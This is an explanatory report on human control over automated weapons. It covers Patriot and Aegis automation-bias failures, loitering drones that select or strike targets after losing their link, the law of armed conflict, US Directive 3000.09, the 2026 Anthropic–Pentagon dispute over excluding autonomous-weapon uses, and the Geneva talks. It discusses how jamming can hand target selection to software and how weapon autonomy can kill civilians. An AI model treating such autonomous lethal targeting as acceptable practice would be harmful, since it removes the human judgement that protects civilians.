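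The 2003 shootdowns did not surprise Hawley. In a 1992 paper for the Army, he had described what research into automation implied for air defence, and an investigator later told him that he had predicted everything that went wrong. He blames the shootdowns on a series of decisions made after Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War.

In that war, crews had used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no shootdowns. The Army came to trust the mode, then reduced operators' training and the experience it required of them.

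Even Patriot's success against Scuds was doubtful. According to official figures, it destroyed 79% of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel, but Bode and Watts cite a congressional report that put the share at less than 9% of those launched. The gap arose partly because the official count included any interceptor that exploded within lethal range of a Scud, whether or not it destroyed the warhead.

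The operators' job had also changed, from taking part in every engagement in semi-automatic mode to watching in automatic mode, when almost nothing happened. The general who asked Hawley's laboratory for help in 2004 described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In that minute, operators had to work out what was in the sky and whether the software had identified it correctly. Long periods without errors had given them little reason to practise either task.

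Training made this worse by concentrating on fixed drills. The Army judged crews ready if they could carry out the steps of an engagement quickly. They got little practice at recognising when the software was wrong, although that was the main reason for having them there. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever mode it is in.

After 2003 the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong. It added checks before an engagement, put situations like the shootdowns into its training, and taught operators how to question the software's classifications. But Hawley wrote that, as of 2017, training was not much longer, people still moved to other jobs before they became proficient, and similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

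He is no longer sure that better training would be enough, because people are poor monitors, as Bainbridge had argued, and simulators cannot easily reproduce the extreme situations in which an operator's judgement matters most. His account draws mainly on his own experience, and he had argued against the automatic mode before the accidents. His account is nevertheless consistent with laboratory findings on automation bias and on how people lose track of a process they only watch.

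### Army and Navy practice compared

Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with Aegis because the two systems can do much the same things, but the Army and the Navy use them differently.

Army guidance made automatic engagement the default partly because ballistic missiles leave so little time to respond. On an Aegis ship, by contrast, several trained officers and sailors help identify a track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned crews that the IFF equipment might be faulty and told them to have aircraft investigate a contact that did not reply. If there was no time for that, they were to assume the contact was an enemy.

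That last instruction limits the protection the Navy's approach can offer. In an emergency there may well be no time, and a civilian airliner might not reply in the expected way. The crew of the *Vincennes* faced both problems three years before the manual appeared.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation's policies shape how far its people trust a machine, and that neither policy prevents every accident. The documents they cite support the first conclusion well. But their comparison cannot show which policy is safer, because it rests on a handful of accidents, 15 years apart, in systems that faced different threats, and because public sources do not record how often crews under either policy stopped a mistaken engagement. The *Gettysburg* shootdown also suggests that the Navy's stated preference for human judgement does not ensure that its crews get enough training to exercise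 it.

### Whether human control has become hollow

Bode and Watts use the same history to argue more broadly that decades of automation have made human control of air defence meaningless in some decisions to fire. Operators once controlled these weapons actively, but now they supervise software that handles more targets at greater speed, and they have to catch its errors without enough time or information.

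They set three conditions for meaningful control: operators must understand how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses; they must understand the situation around them; and they must be able to question the software's output. Operators also need the power to abort, but it is of little use if they have no basis for deciding when to use it.

The loss of Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 near Tehran in January 2020 shows how easily these conditions can fail. Iranian officials said that the crew of a Tor-M1, a short-range missile system, mistook the airliner for a cruise missile. The crew had received warnings that cruise missiles were on their way and had little view of other air traffic. They tried to get approval from their superiors, but the message did not go through. They had about ten seconds to decide, and they fired. Officials blamed human error, but Bode and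 Watts object that this blames the lowest-ranking people for problems in how states design and run such systems.

Bode and Watts also fear that if everyone treats existing practice as acceptable, a brief and poorly informed veto will become the standard for other weapons too. Militaries in at least 89 countries have air-defence systems, and international talks on autonomous weapons have mostly concentrated on future technology. Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty, has said that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seem to remain under meaningful human control, because they work within tight limits, aim at munitions and can be overridden.

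Bode and Watts's case is strongest on what an operator can know. Patriot operators in 2003 had the authority to refuse or stop an engagement, but little besides the software's classification to base a refusal on. The claim that control has declined over time is harder to establish. Bode and Watts examined the features of 28 systems and studied accidents in detail, but they did not observe crews in normal service, where they would have found successful interventions. The *Vincennes* crew had far more control than a Patriot crew in automatic mode and still killed 290 people. More automation also does not always leave the operator with less information. An upgrade to the French Crotale system gave its crew an infrared camera, which lets them see whether an object on the radar is an aircraft or a toy drone.

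### The problem of a missile salvo

Defenders of automatic modes reply that no crew could counter a large missile attack by hand. If 12 missiles will arrive within a minute and an operator needs 10 seconds to assess each one and approve a shot, she can deal with only six. More operators would help, but they would have to avoid choosing the same targets. Intercepting even one ballistic missile also involves calculations too fast and complex for people to take part in directly.

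Despite his criticisms, Hawley thinks a high level of autonomy is clearly necessary against a mass attack, and that operators who trust the software too little can also cause disaster by holding it back. After the F/A-18 was lost, the US Air Force allowed Patriot batteries to fire only with its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. That prevented further mistakes, but an incoming ballistic missile would often have landed before permission arrived. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at targets Patriot was defending, so nobody found out how much damage the restriction would have allowed.

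The argument justifies automatic fire against missiles that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle. It doesn't justify leaving the same mode on during quiet periods, or using it against aircraft, which usually allow more time and may have people inside. Letting the software fire by itself only at ballistic missiles, and requiring approval for everything else, does not always protect aircraft. The batteries that shot down the F/A-18 were already in an automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the software had reported a ballistic missile where there was none.

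## Drones that finish an attack without a link to their operator

The pilot of a small attack drone can lose all control of it, unlike the crew of an air-defence system in automatic mode, who may have only seconds to stop a shot but still have working controls. Both armies in Ukraine jam radio signals to cut drones off from their pilots, so each drone needs a fallback for when nobody can steer it or call off the attack.

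Many of these drones are loitering munitions, which carry an explosive, can circle while they look for a target, and destroy themselves when they hit it. The three main arrangements for operating without a link differ in when a person makes the last decision.

| Arrangement | Last human decision | What can change afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person picks the target and the drone steers the last stretch | Confirming that target, usually shortly before impact | The target may move or surrender, and other people may come near it |
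| A person picks an area and a kind of target, and the weapon searches | Sending the weapon there, perhaps hours before impact | Anyone or anything may enter or leave the area |
| The weapon aborts if it loses contact | Letting the attack continue, up to the moment the link fails | The attack is over, but an armed drone still has to come down somewhere |

The longer the time between the decision and the impact, the more likely a civilian is to arrive in the meantime. Suppose civilian cars pass a point on a road at random, one every ten minutes on average. The chance that at least one passes during a final approach of 20 seconds is about 3%. If a weapon monitors the same point for half an hour, the chance rises to 95%.

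### When a person picks the target

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a widely used system of the first kind. The pilot steers the drone by its video feed until she finds and confirms a target. She then hands over the steering, and the drone flies itself into the target. While the link lasts, she can still adjust its path slightly.

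The operator chooses the target, then gives up control of the steering. The drone is therefore not an autonomous weapon system in the usual sense of one that selects its own targets. Unlike a car or a rover, it has no procedure for handing control back.

In this design, jamming is the reason for the transfer, but the pilot's command triggers it. In other designs, losing the signal triggers the transfer. Ukraine said that the drones it sent against Russian military aircraft in June 2025 used AI to find and strike their targets when the signal failed, according to a *Business Insider* report shared by the Institute for the Study of War. A pilot who hands over control deliberately has just looked at the target, but a lost signal can trigger the transfer before she has looked properly.

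Even a pilot who deliberately confirms a target may be relying on the software's classification, as Patriot crews did in 2003. Martyshchenko's *«Знайшов – уразив»*, a Radio Svoboda report from October 2026, quotes someone praising AI that can spot a target a kilometre away and mark it with a square when the person may not see it at all.

After the handover, soldiers may climb out of a truck and surrender, or a civilian may walk up to it. Software that only tracks the truck will not respond to either.

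### When a person picks an area

The second arrangement is decades old. Israel Aerospace Industries developed Harpy in the 1980s to destroy air-defence radars. A crew sends it to an area, where it circles until it detects a transmitting radar, then dives at the radar without anyone approving that target. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, lists Harpy with Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot among weapons that have long been able to attack without a person authorising each shot.

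Harpy's class of target is narrow, since few other things transmit like an air-defence radar, but it cannot tell whether people live next to the radar. The company later built Harop, which can leave more of the decision to a person because its camera and link let an operator choose the target and break off the attack.

Software that learns from examples to recognise objects by camera can search for much broader classes, such as trucks, which civilians also drive. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that engineers could trace why older rule-based systems acted as they did, but learned software may give confident but wrong answers in surroundings that differ from its training data.

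The same drone can be used under either of the first two arrangements. In The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, an officer of Ukraine's Azov corps says that each unit takes a section of road and sends drones there in "hunting mode". The software can recognise a type of vehicle and attack it without an operator, but the corps's policy requires an operator to make the decision. Changing that policy could therefore move the last human decision from just before impact to before launch, without any change to the drone.

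A Russian attack in July 2026 appears to have used the second arrangement. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports the account of Ukrainian commanders and investigators. People had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, where it chose its exact target itself, most likely propane tanks. It crashed into a wall on the way and exploded, killing three civilians.

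The evidence that nobody was steering the drones is fairly strong. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the same reporting, says the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and that none of the roughly six in the group was transmitting. The evidence that the software chose the target is harder to check because it comes from Ukrainian experts who examined the code. Reporters saw the debris of two similar drones, but their article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the civilians.

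It is also unclear how much the machine's choice of target contributed to the deaths. People had chosen to attack a petrol station, and the drone exploded before it reached the tanks. A drone steered by a pilot or aimed at fixed coordinates could have killed the same three people.

CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) concludes that Russia had probably already used another fully autonomous drone, the V2U. Ukrainian analysts found no parts that would let an operator control it, and its behaviour suggested that it chose targets independently. The study says that Russia kept developing its use of the V2U despite civilian casualties. But Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher, told Kramer that Zaporizhzhia would be the first documented case of such a Russian drone killing civilians. Both statements can be true if the earlier casualties were injuries,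 or if any deaths were poorly documented.

Ukraine may have used such weapons earlier. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, claimed that ten drones cut their own links near Chasiv Yar in mid-2024, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers without human approval. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and that such attacks may leave no operator logs or video, which makes them hard to investigate. According to Meduza, the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has acknowledged tests in Crimea of systems that select their own targets, with no deaths reported so far.

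### When the weapon gives up

Large reusable drones generally follow the third arrangement. If an American Reaper loses its link, it flies a programmed route, much as a civil uncrewed aircraft does. It does not fire its missiles, because firing them requires a command from the crew.

This arrangement resembles level 5 on the ten-level scale. It is stricter if the weapon needs contact with its operator until impact, because approval has to last for the whole attack.

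A small one-way drone has no comparable safe state. It carries an explosive and often cannot fly home, so aborting an attack means crashing or destroying itself in the air. If it crashes without exploding, it may injure whoever finds it. The enemy may also study it, as Ukrainian investigators did with Russian drones that failed to detonate.

The designer also has to decide how long the signal must be interrupted before the link counts as lost. Suppose the final approach takes a minute, and interruptions long enough to cause an abort occur at random, once a minute on average. About 63% of attacks would then end before impact, although nobody had decided to stop them. A longer allowance would let more attacks finish, but the weapon could fly for longer without anyone able to intervene.

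### How widely armies use them

Ukraine bought nearly two million drones in 2024, according to CSIS, of which 10,000, or about 0.5%, were AI-enhanced. Bondar estimated in Breaking Defense (2025) that Ukraine's military wanted to raise that share to at least half in 2025. Around the middle of that year, the Institute for the Study of War still judged that neither Ukraine nor Russia was using AI drones at scale.

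Use has since grown quickly. Trench Art, a newsletter on military technology, dates the large-scale spread of AI guidance to 2025 for short-range drones and 2026 for those that fly further. An unnamed defence source told the military publisher Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets, an American-designed drone, in strikes against Russia over three months (Rozouvan, 2026). That is roughly 110 a day. The source said that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting.

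"AI targeting" can mean that the software proposed the target, chose it or only followed it. In NV's *How U.S.-made AI Hornet drones paralyze Russian logistics on Pokrovsk front*, a reporter who spent several days with a Ukrainian crew describes an operator confirming each vehicle before the drone guides itself to impact. But Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, a reposted France 24 report, warns that the precise role of AI in these strikes is very hard to establish. The figure of 10,000 Hornets therefore doesn't show that a machine chose the target in that many attacks.

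Russian claims need the same caution. ZALA Aero, which makes the Lancet loitering munition, has said it hit fast-moving naval drones. Ukrainian specialists told CSIS that footage of one such strike looked more like a person had steered the munition to the end. A Lancet operator has described switching on an AI aid to guide the final approach.

Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that had autonomous guidance, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. She adds that some Russian designs can also find and select targets without an operator, but this does not establish that the drones used against Kyiv did so. US Army soldiers launched Hornet strike drones during NATO exercises in Eastern Europe in 2026, according to Litnarovych in *US Forces Launch Ukraine-Tested Hornet Strike Drones in Major NATO Exercises*.

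The best-known hit rates come from the 2025 CSIS study, which drew on interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers. It reports that autonomous guidance raises the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, and that one or two drones can now do what used to take eight or nine. These figures are consistent, since a hit takes about eight attempts on average at a 12% success rate and 1.3 at 75%.

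These figures do not come from a controlled trial, however. According to the same study, highly skilled pilots already succeeded 30–50% of the time without the aid, so their gain would be closer to twofold than fourfold. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* reports that an unnamed Ukrainian official told Reuters the rate for manually controlled drones had fallen to 30–50% in 2024. None of these rates measures how often a drone hit an object that had been wrongly chosen as the target.

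### The case for continuing

The military argument is that a drone which stops whenever it loses contact is easy to defeat, because an army could protect a vehicle by jamming radio signals around it. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex recalls a strike 20 kilometres away on what appeared to be a Russian tank, and says his team could not have hit it without the extra guidance.

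Hills and buildings block signals even without jamming, and CSIS mentions delays of two to three seconds between pilot and drone. A pilot chasing a truck cannot make a move and then wait to see the result, as Sheridan and Ferrell's operators did, so the drone has to correct its own course.

A humanitarian argument also supports letting a drone continue toward a target that a person has already confirmed. A drone that loses contact with its pilot in the last few seconds is still moving fast and carrying an explosive, and may come down on someone else. An artillery crew cannot recall a shell either. Some experts whom Kramer cites go further, arguing that future weapons should be required to have AI because shells and unguided bombs cannot detect what they are about to hit.

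The comparison with a shell is limited because a shell lands near where the crew aimed it, while a drone follows its target. If the truck drives into a village, the drone follows it there, and the person who judged that the road was empty cannot stop the attack.

The argument is much weaker for a weapon that searches an area for targets. Nobody has confirmed a target, so letting the weapon continue without a link means letting it decide what to hit, and losing the link doesn't make it any better at telling an army truck from a farmer's.

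Drones can sometimes keep the link, too. Some trail an optical fibre, which radio jamming does not affect. UNITED24 Media, citing the German newspaper *Bild*, describes Hornets whose software highlights possible targets for an operator to approve over a satellite connection. The Azov officer estimated that electronic warfare makes up only about 10% of Russia's efforts to stop drones, which also include nets, shotguns and interceptor drones. If that holds for other units, jamming is a reason to remove the operator in fewer cases than it first appears.

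### A trigger in the enemy's hands

Civilian systems usually transfer control in response to the state of the operator or the machine, for instance when a pilot has too much to do. A lost link shows only that messages are not getting through. If a drone takes over a decision when its link is lost, the enemy can choose when and where that happens by turning on a jammer.

How serious jamming is depends on what the operator has already decided. If she has confirmed the target, she loses the chance to correct the drone or reconsider. But if the drone starts searching for targets when it loses the signal, then the drone selects them instead of the operator. An enemy who knew it would do this could turn on a jammer near decoys, or in a place where an attack would kill civilians and embarrass the attacker.

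Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the benefits and dangers of autonomy have the same source. A machine that can act without communications is most useful where nobody can recall it. Enemies will also try to deceive its software. According to NV, Russian crews have painted zebra stripes on trucks to confuse the Hornet. The Ukrainian operators NV interviewed were unimpressed, but they had an obvious reason to play down a countermeasure against their own drone.

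Jamming by the attacker's own side can also cause a drone to finish an attack without its operator. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, who commanded Ukraine's drone forces, told CSIS that friendly jamming often interferes with Ukrainian drones. A drone that reacts to a lost signal cannot tell whether an enemy jammer, a friendly jammer or a hill blocked it.

If every weapon aborts its attack when it loses contact with its operator, the enemy can reliably protect itself by jamming, and commanders will be under pressure to relax the rule. Ukraine bans fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage of an attack, but Tom's Hardware reports that officials have talked to defence companies about loosening the ban.

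### Calling off an attack

Some weapons let their operators stop or divert an attack after it has begun. The operator of Switchblade, an American loitering munition, can call off an attack after committing the weapon to it, and Harop's operator can break off a dive. A Reaper crew that has fired a laser-guided missile can move the laser spot to empty ground if a civilian comes into view, so that the missile explodes there.

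The last-stretch guidance that CSIS describes gives the pilot less control, allowing only small corrections. In NV's account of the Hornet, the operator's confirmation is the last human act. An operator who has just seen a child beside the truck would find an abort command more useful than a small correction, but both need a working link.

Delay also limits the operator's ability to intervene. Suppose it takes three seconds in total for the picture to reach her and her command to reach the drone, and she needs one second to react. She cannot save anyone who appears in the last four seconds before impact, even if the link never drops. If the final approach takes 20 seconds, she has a chance to save only people who appear in the first 16.

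With a good link, an operator can call off an attack using either kind of abort. If the link is jammed, a weapon that needs a message to stop will carry on, while one that needs messages to continue will stop. A weapon with an abort button therefore still needs a rule for what to do when it receives no messages.

A designer can also combine the rules, so that after losing contact the drone continues its attack only if a person has already confirmed that particular target, and otherwise aborts. Jamming could then no longer leave the choice of target to the software, but it could still prevent the operator from calling off the strike if a soldier raises his hands after she has confirmed it.

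## What law and military policy require of human control over weapons

The law of armed conflict protects a soldier who surrenders, even if a drone operator confirmed his truck as a target a few seconds earlier. Its main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified the treaty but accepts many of its rules as customary law. They bind whoever plans an attack or decides to carry it out. Three duties matter most here:

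- Distinction. An attacker may aim only at fighters and military objects. Nobody may attack civilians who are taking no direct part in the fighting, or a fighter who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight.
- Proportionality. An attack is unlawful if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
- Precautions. The attacker must do what is feasible to verify the target and reduce civilian harm. The attacker must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

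### Judgements that go out of date

Some of these judgements last longer than others. A tank will still be a tank half an hour later, but a truck that carried ammunition in the morning may carry a family in the afternoon, and a soldier can surrender in a second.

Whether an attack is proportionate can change even if no civilian moves. Suppose a commander sends three loitering munitions against one radar and accepts a small risk to people nearby. If the first munition destroys the radar, the other two would endanger those people for no military gain.

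The duty to cancel an attack lasts until it is too late to stop the weapon, but it applies only if a reason to cancel becomes apparent to someone. An operator watching by video may see a child beside the truck, but she will not if jamming has cut the link. The treaty does not spell out whether she should have kept a way of finding out. The duty to take feasible precautions suggests that she should if she can, but governments disagree about how far that duty goes.

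The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* holds that duties under the law of war bind people, not weapons. On that view, a drone does not have to weigh proportionality itself, but whoever launches it has to judge in advance what may happen before it explodes. That judgment is much easier to make for a 20-second final approach than for a half-hour search.

### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British advocacy organisation, is named after the article of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions that requires governments to review the legality of new weapons. In 2013 it introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate on autonomous weapons. It wanted governments to decide what people must do in an attack, a separate question from which machines count as autonomous.

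Roff and Moyes (2016) developed the idea in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for diplomats. Their first premise was that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force with no human control at all. Their second was that a person who presses a button whenever a computer prompts her, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. Patriot operators who approved a shot in 2003 relying on the software came close to this.

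Their paper lists four elements of meaningful control:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user has accurate information about the intended outcome, the way the weapon works and the place where she is using it.
- A person judges and acts in time, and can still intervene in time.
- Somebody is accountable for the result.

A drone pilot who confirms a truck on a clear video feed may meet most of these conditions. If jamming then cuts the link, she has made a timely judgement but can no longer intervene. Roff and Moyes do not say how much of one element can make up for the lack of another, or define "timely" numerically. This vagueness has made the phrase easier for governments to support, but an engineer would need further instructions to build a weapon that complies with it.

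Governments have also adopted competing phrases. According to The Cove, an Australian Army professional education website, 42 states called for meaningful human control in a joint statement in September 2025. NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". British policy uses "appropriate human oversight" in one document and "meaningful human control" in the wider framework, so a government's choice of words is not always a good guide to its position.

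### The American standard

American policy predates the campaigners' phrase. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department's 2023 directive of the same name replaced it and kept those words.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the US government calls "appropriate" a flexible term, and that the right level of human judgement can differ between weapons, situations and even functions of the same weapon. People can exercise this judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, without controlling it manually. US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, contrary to many news reports.

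In practice, the two standards differ mainly over what happens after launch. A commander who studies an area, chooses a suitable weapon and sends it to search may have exercised appropriate judgement, even if nobody can reach the weapon afterwards. Under Roff and Moyes's elements, losing any chance to intervene would count against her. The difference is smaller for a short, well-understood attack, because little can change before impact.

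The American government argues that automated targeting can hit military objects more accurately and with less harm to civilians. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks, and found that it did not radically change the original. Both arguments can be right, because people may still be unable to stop a mistaken attack by a more accurate weapon.

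### Directive 3000.09 in 2026

On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so a newer version may have changed the January 2023 provisions described here.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. In a letter to the defence secretary a week after the order, US Senator Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid update could put American and allied troops at risk. He asked what safeguards there would be if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any change within 30 days and explain it.

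The memorandum requires AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, and it holds commanders accountable for civil liberties and privacy. It does not repeat the phrase about human judgement. Its requirements are compatible with the existing standard, but a system could be controllable in this sense without a person approving each target.

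### What counts as autonomous

The 2023 directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. The examples in this table apply its definitions to weapons from the previous two sections.

| Category | What it means | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semi-autonomous | The weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected | A drone that steers itself into a truck its pilot has confirmed |
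| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon selects and engages targets, but an operator can intervene and stop it | Patriot in automatic mode |
| Autonomous without supervision | The weapon selects and engages targets after activation, and nobody can intervene | Harpy searching for radars |

A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group of targets, but a model of tank does not. A drone set to attack any military truck on a stretch of road is therefore autonomous, even though a person chose the road and the kind of target.

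Autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The largest exception covers operator-supervised weapons that target equipment to defend against sudden or massed attacks. Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx fit this description. But the equipment they target can have people inside, as was the case with the aircraft that Patriot shot down in 2003.

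The exception has grown since 2012, when it covered the defence of crewed bases and vehicles. In 2023 the Department of Defense extended it to weapons networked with the base or vehicle they protect, and to the defence of uncrewed vehicles. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review for urgent military need. The defence act for 2026 requires the department to tell Congress about such waivers.

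Some technology that influences a decision to fire may fall outside the directive. CNAS, a Washington research institute, compared the two versions and found that the new wording limits the directive to armed platforms, which excludes unarmed surveillance drones (CNAS 2023). If such a drone classifies a vehicle as hostile and reports it to a gun crew, the crew's decision may depend mostly on the drone's software. *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system.

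### Taking back control

The directive's rules on taking back control mostly concern the design of the controls. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls and see the system's status, and they must have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The 2023 version added that the controls should show, for example, which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will.

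That addition addresses the kind of mode confusion that led to the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003. A display that showed "will fire when ready" might have prevented the loss if the officer at headquarters could also see the display.

For operator-supervised weapons, the operator must be able to stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The deadline therefore depends on how soon that damage would occur. If a Patriot battery launches an interceptor at an airliner, for example, the operator must be able to abort before the interceptor reaches it.

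Before a weapon enters service, officials must verify that its controls and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate judgement. Reviewers could require trials in which operators have to notice that the software has misidentified an aircraft, or they could accept a drill in which operators only have to carry out the steps correctly. The Army used to judge Patriot crews by drills of the second kind.

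### Ending an engagement

The directive requires a weapon to complete its engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. The 2012 version mentioned only the time limit.

Suppose a commander gives a drone 30 minutes to find a missile launcher in a certain valley. If it has found nothing when the time runs out, it has to stop or request instructions. If jamming has cut the link, it has to stop.

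But if the link fails after five minutes, this rule alone lets the drone continue for the remaining 25, because it is still within its limits. The same is true if a bus full of civilians enters the valley, unless the commander made the absence of civilians one of the limits and the drone can recognise them. The rule works well against a weapon that travels too far or searches too long, but much less well against a change inside the permitted area.

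The directive also does not specify how a weapon should end an engagement, which matters most for small attack drones that cannot fly home.

### Lost communications

The 2012 version had a separate rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. If the communications link failed or deteriorated, the weapon could engage only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. A drone could therefore finish an attack on a truck the operator had selected, but could not choose another target itself.

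The Department of Defense left this rule out in 2023, though the omission probably has less legal effect than it appears to. Both the old and new versions require senior approval for a drone that starts choosing targets when it loses contact, and neither bans it outright. The old version required approval because the drone did not qualify for the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons, while the new one requires it because the drone has an autonomous mode.

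The 2023 directive dropped a plain instruction that engineers could test by switching off the radio and watching what the drone did. It instead lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure, and requires designers to reduce the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Officials are left to decide what risk is acceptable when the link fails.

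### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, disagreed over who could rule out particular uses of its models. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Pentagon order called for suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance in the United States. In February and March, the Pentagon responded with what the magazine calls unprecedented coercive actions.

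Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said publicly in February that fully autonomous weapons might prove important for national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough to run them. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement and would not let a company dictate its operational decisions.

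Those positions on weapons are closer than the dispute suggests. Neither side proposed putting Claude in charge of an autonomous weapon immediately or ruled out such weapons for good. They disagreed about who should decide when the technology is ready. "Any lawful use" includes autonomous weapons, because American policy permits them after review. Anthropic wanted the contract to exclude them until the technology is ready.

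The Pentagon can argue that officials who answer to an elected government should make this decision, and that troops cannot rely on software whose maker may object during a war. But a developer may know its model's weaknesses better than the reviewers do, and the deputy secretary can waive the review.

In its June memorandum, the White House sided with the Pentagon. It told agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, prevent its use, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year. A remote switch controlled by a supplier would be dangerous in battle, particularly if an enemy found a way to use it. But without one, stopping a faulty weapon depends entirely on the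 military's own controls and procedures.

The term "fully autonomous" would be hard to apply in a contract. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and that people often confuse the narrower categories. Patriot's automatic mode is autonomous under the directive, but it is not "fully autonomous" if that means no person can intervene.

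### The Geneva conference of November 2026

International talks on autonomous weapons have taken place mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as blinding lasers. Its members began the talks in 2014 and formed a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in 2017. *Towards Multilateral Policy on AWS* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), described 2026 as a turning point because the convention's Seventh Review Conference would have to decide the next steps.

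The conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to the legal news site Jurist, the 128 member states instead gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. They put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework until the draft is finished.

The convention works by consensus, so a few governments could block the mandate that most others wanted. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. It also cited its 2024 paper, which called for balancing humanitarian concerns against national defence interests.

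Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the call for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, counted 98 states in favor under the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes those states less strongly, as "supporting or open to negotiating" one. Supporting a binding instrument is different from supporting a pre-emptive ban, which about 30 countries have called for, according to the Congressional Research Service.

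Russia is right that existing law applies, because using a machine does not release anyone from the duties of distinction and proportionality. But that does not settle whether an attacker must remain able to call off a weapon after launch. Most participating governments argued that the existing rules were not written with automated targeting decisions in mind.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, had warned during the conference that governments had to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force, in its statement of 18 November, *Autonomous weapons* (2026). Afterwards it said it regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate" mandate for binding rules. Since 2021 it has recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and limiting the rest. Switzerland, whose ambassador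 presided over the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward".

The wording on human control is also still undecided. The experts' 2025 working draft used "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American term with the campaigners' term. "Context-appropriate" leaves much the same flexibility as "appropriate" in the American directive. "Control" goes further, but only if the final text explains what a person must be able to do.

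An earlier report by the group, from 2023, was more concrete. It called on governments to limit, where necessary, the kinds of targets such weapons can attack and the duration, area and scale of their operation. Such limits work without a radio link and make it less likely that a person will need to intervene, but they do not make intervening easier.

### Which parts of a transfer the rules cover

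Existing rules cover some parts of a transfer of control much better than others.

| Part | Law of armed conflict | 2023 American directive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | It becomes apparent that the attack would be unlawful | The weapon cannot finish within its intended limits |
| Decision rule | Cancel or suspend the attack | End the engagement or get more input from the operator |
| Takeover | No rule on time or attention | Clear controls, visible status and trained operators, but no minimum time |
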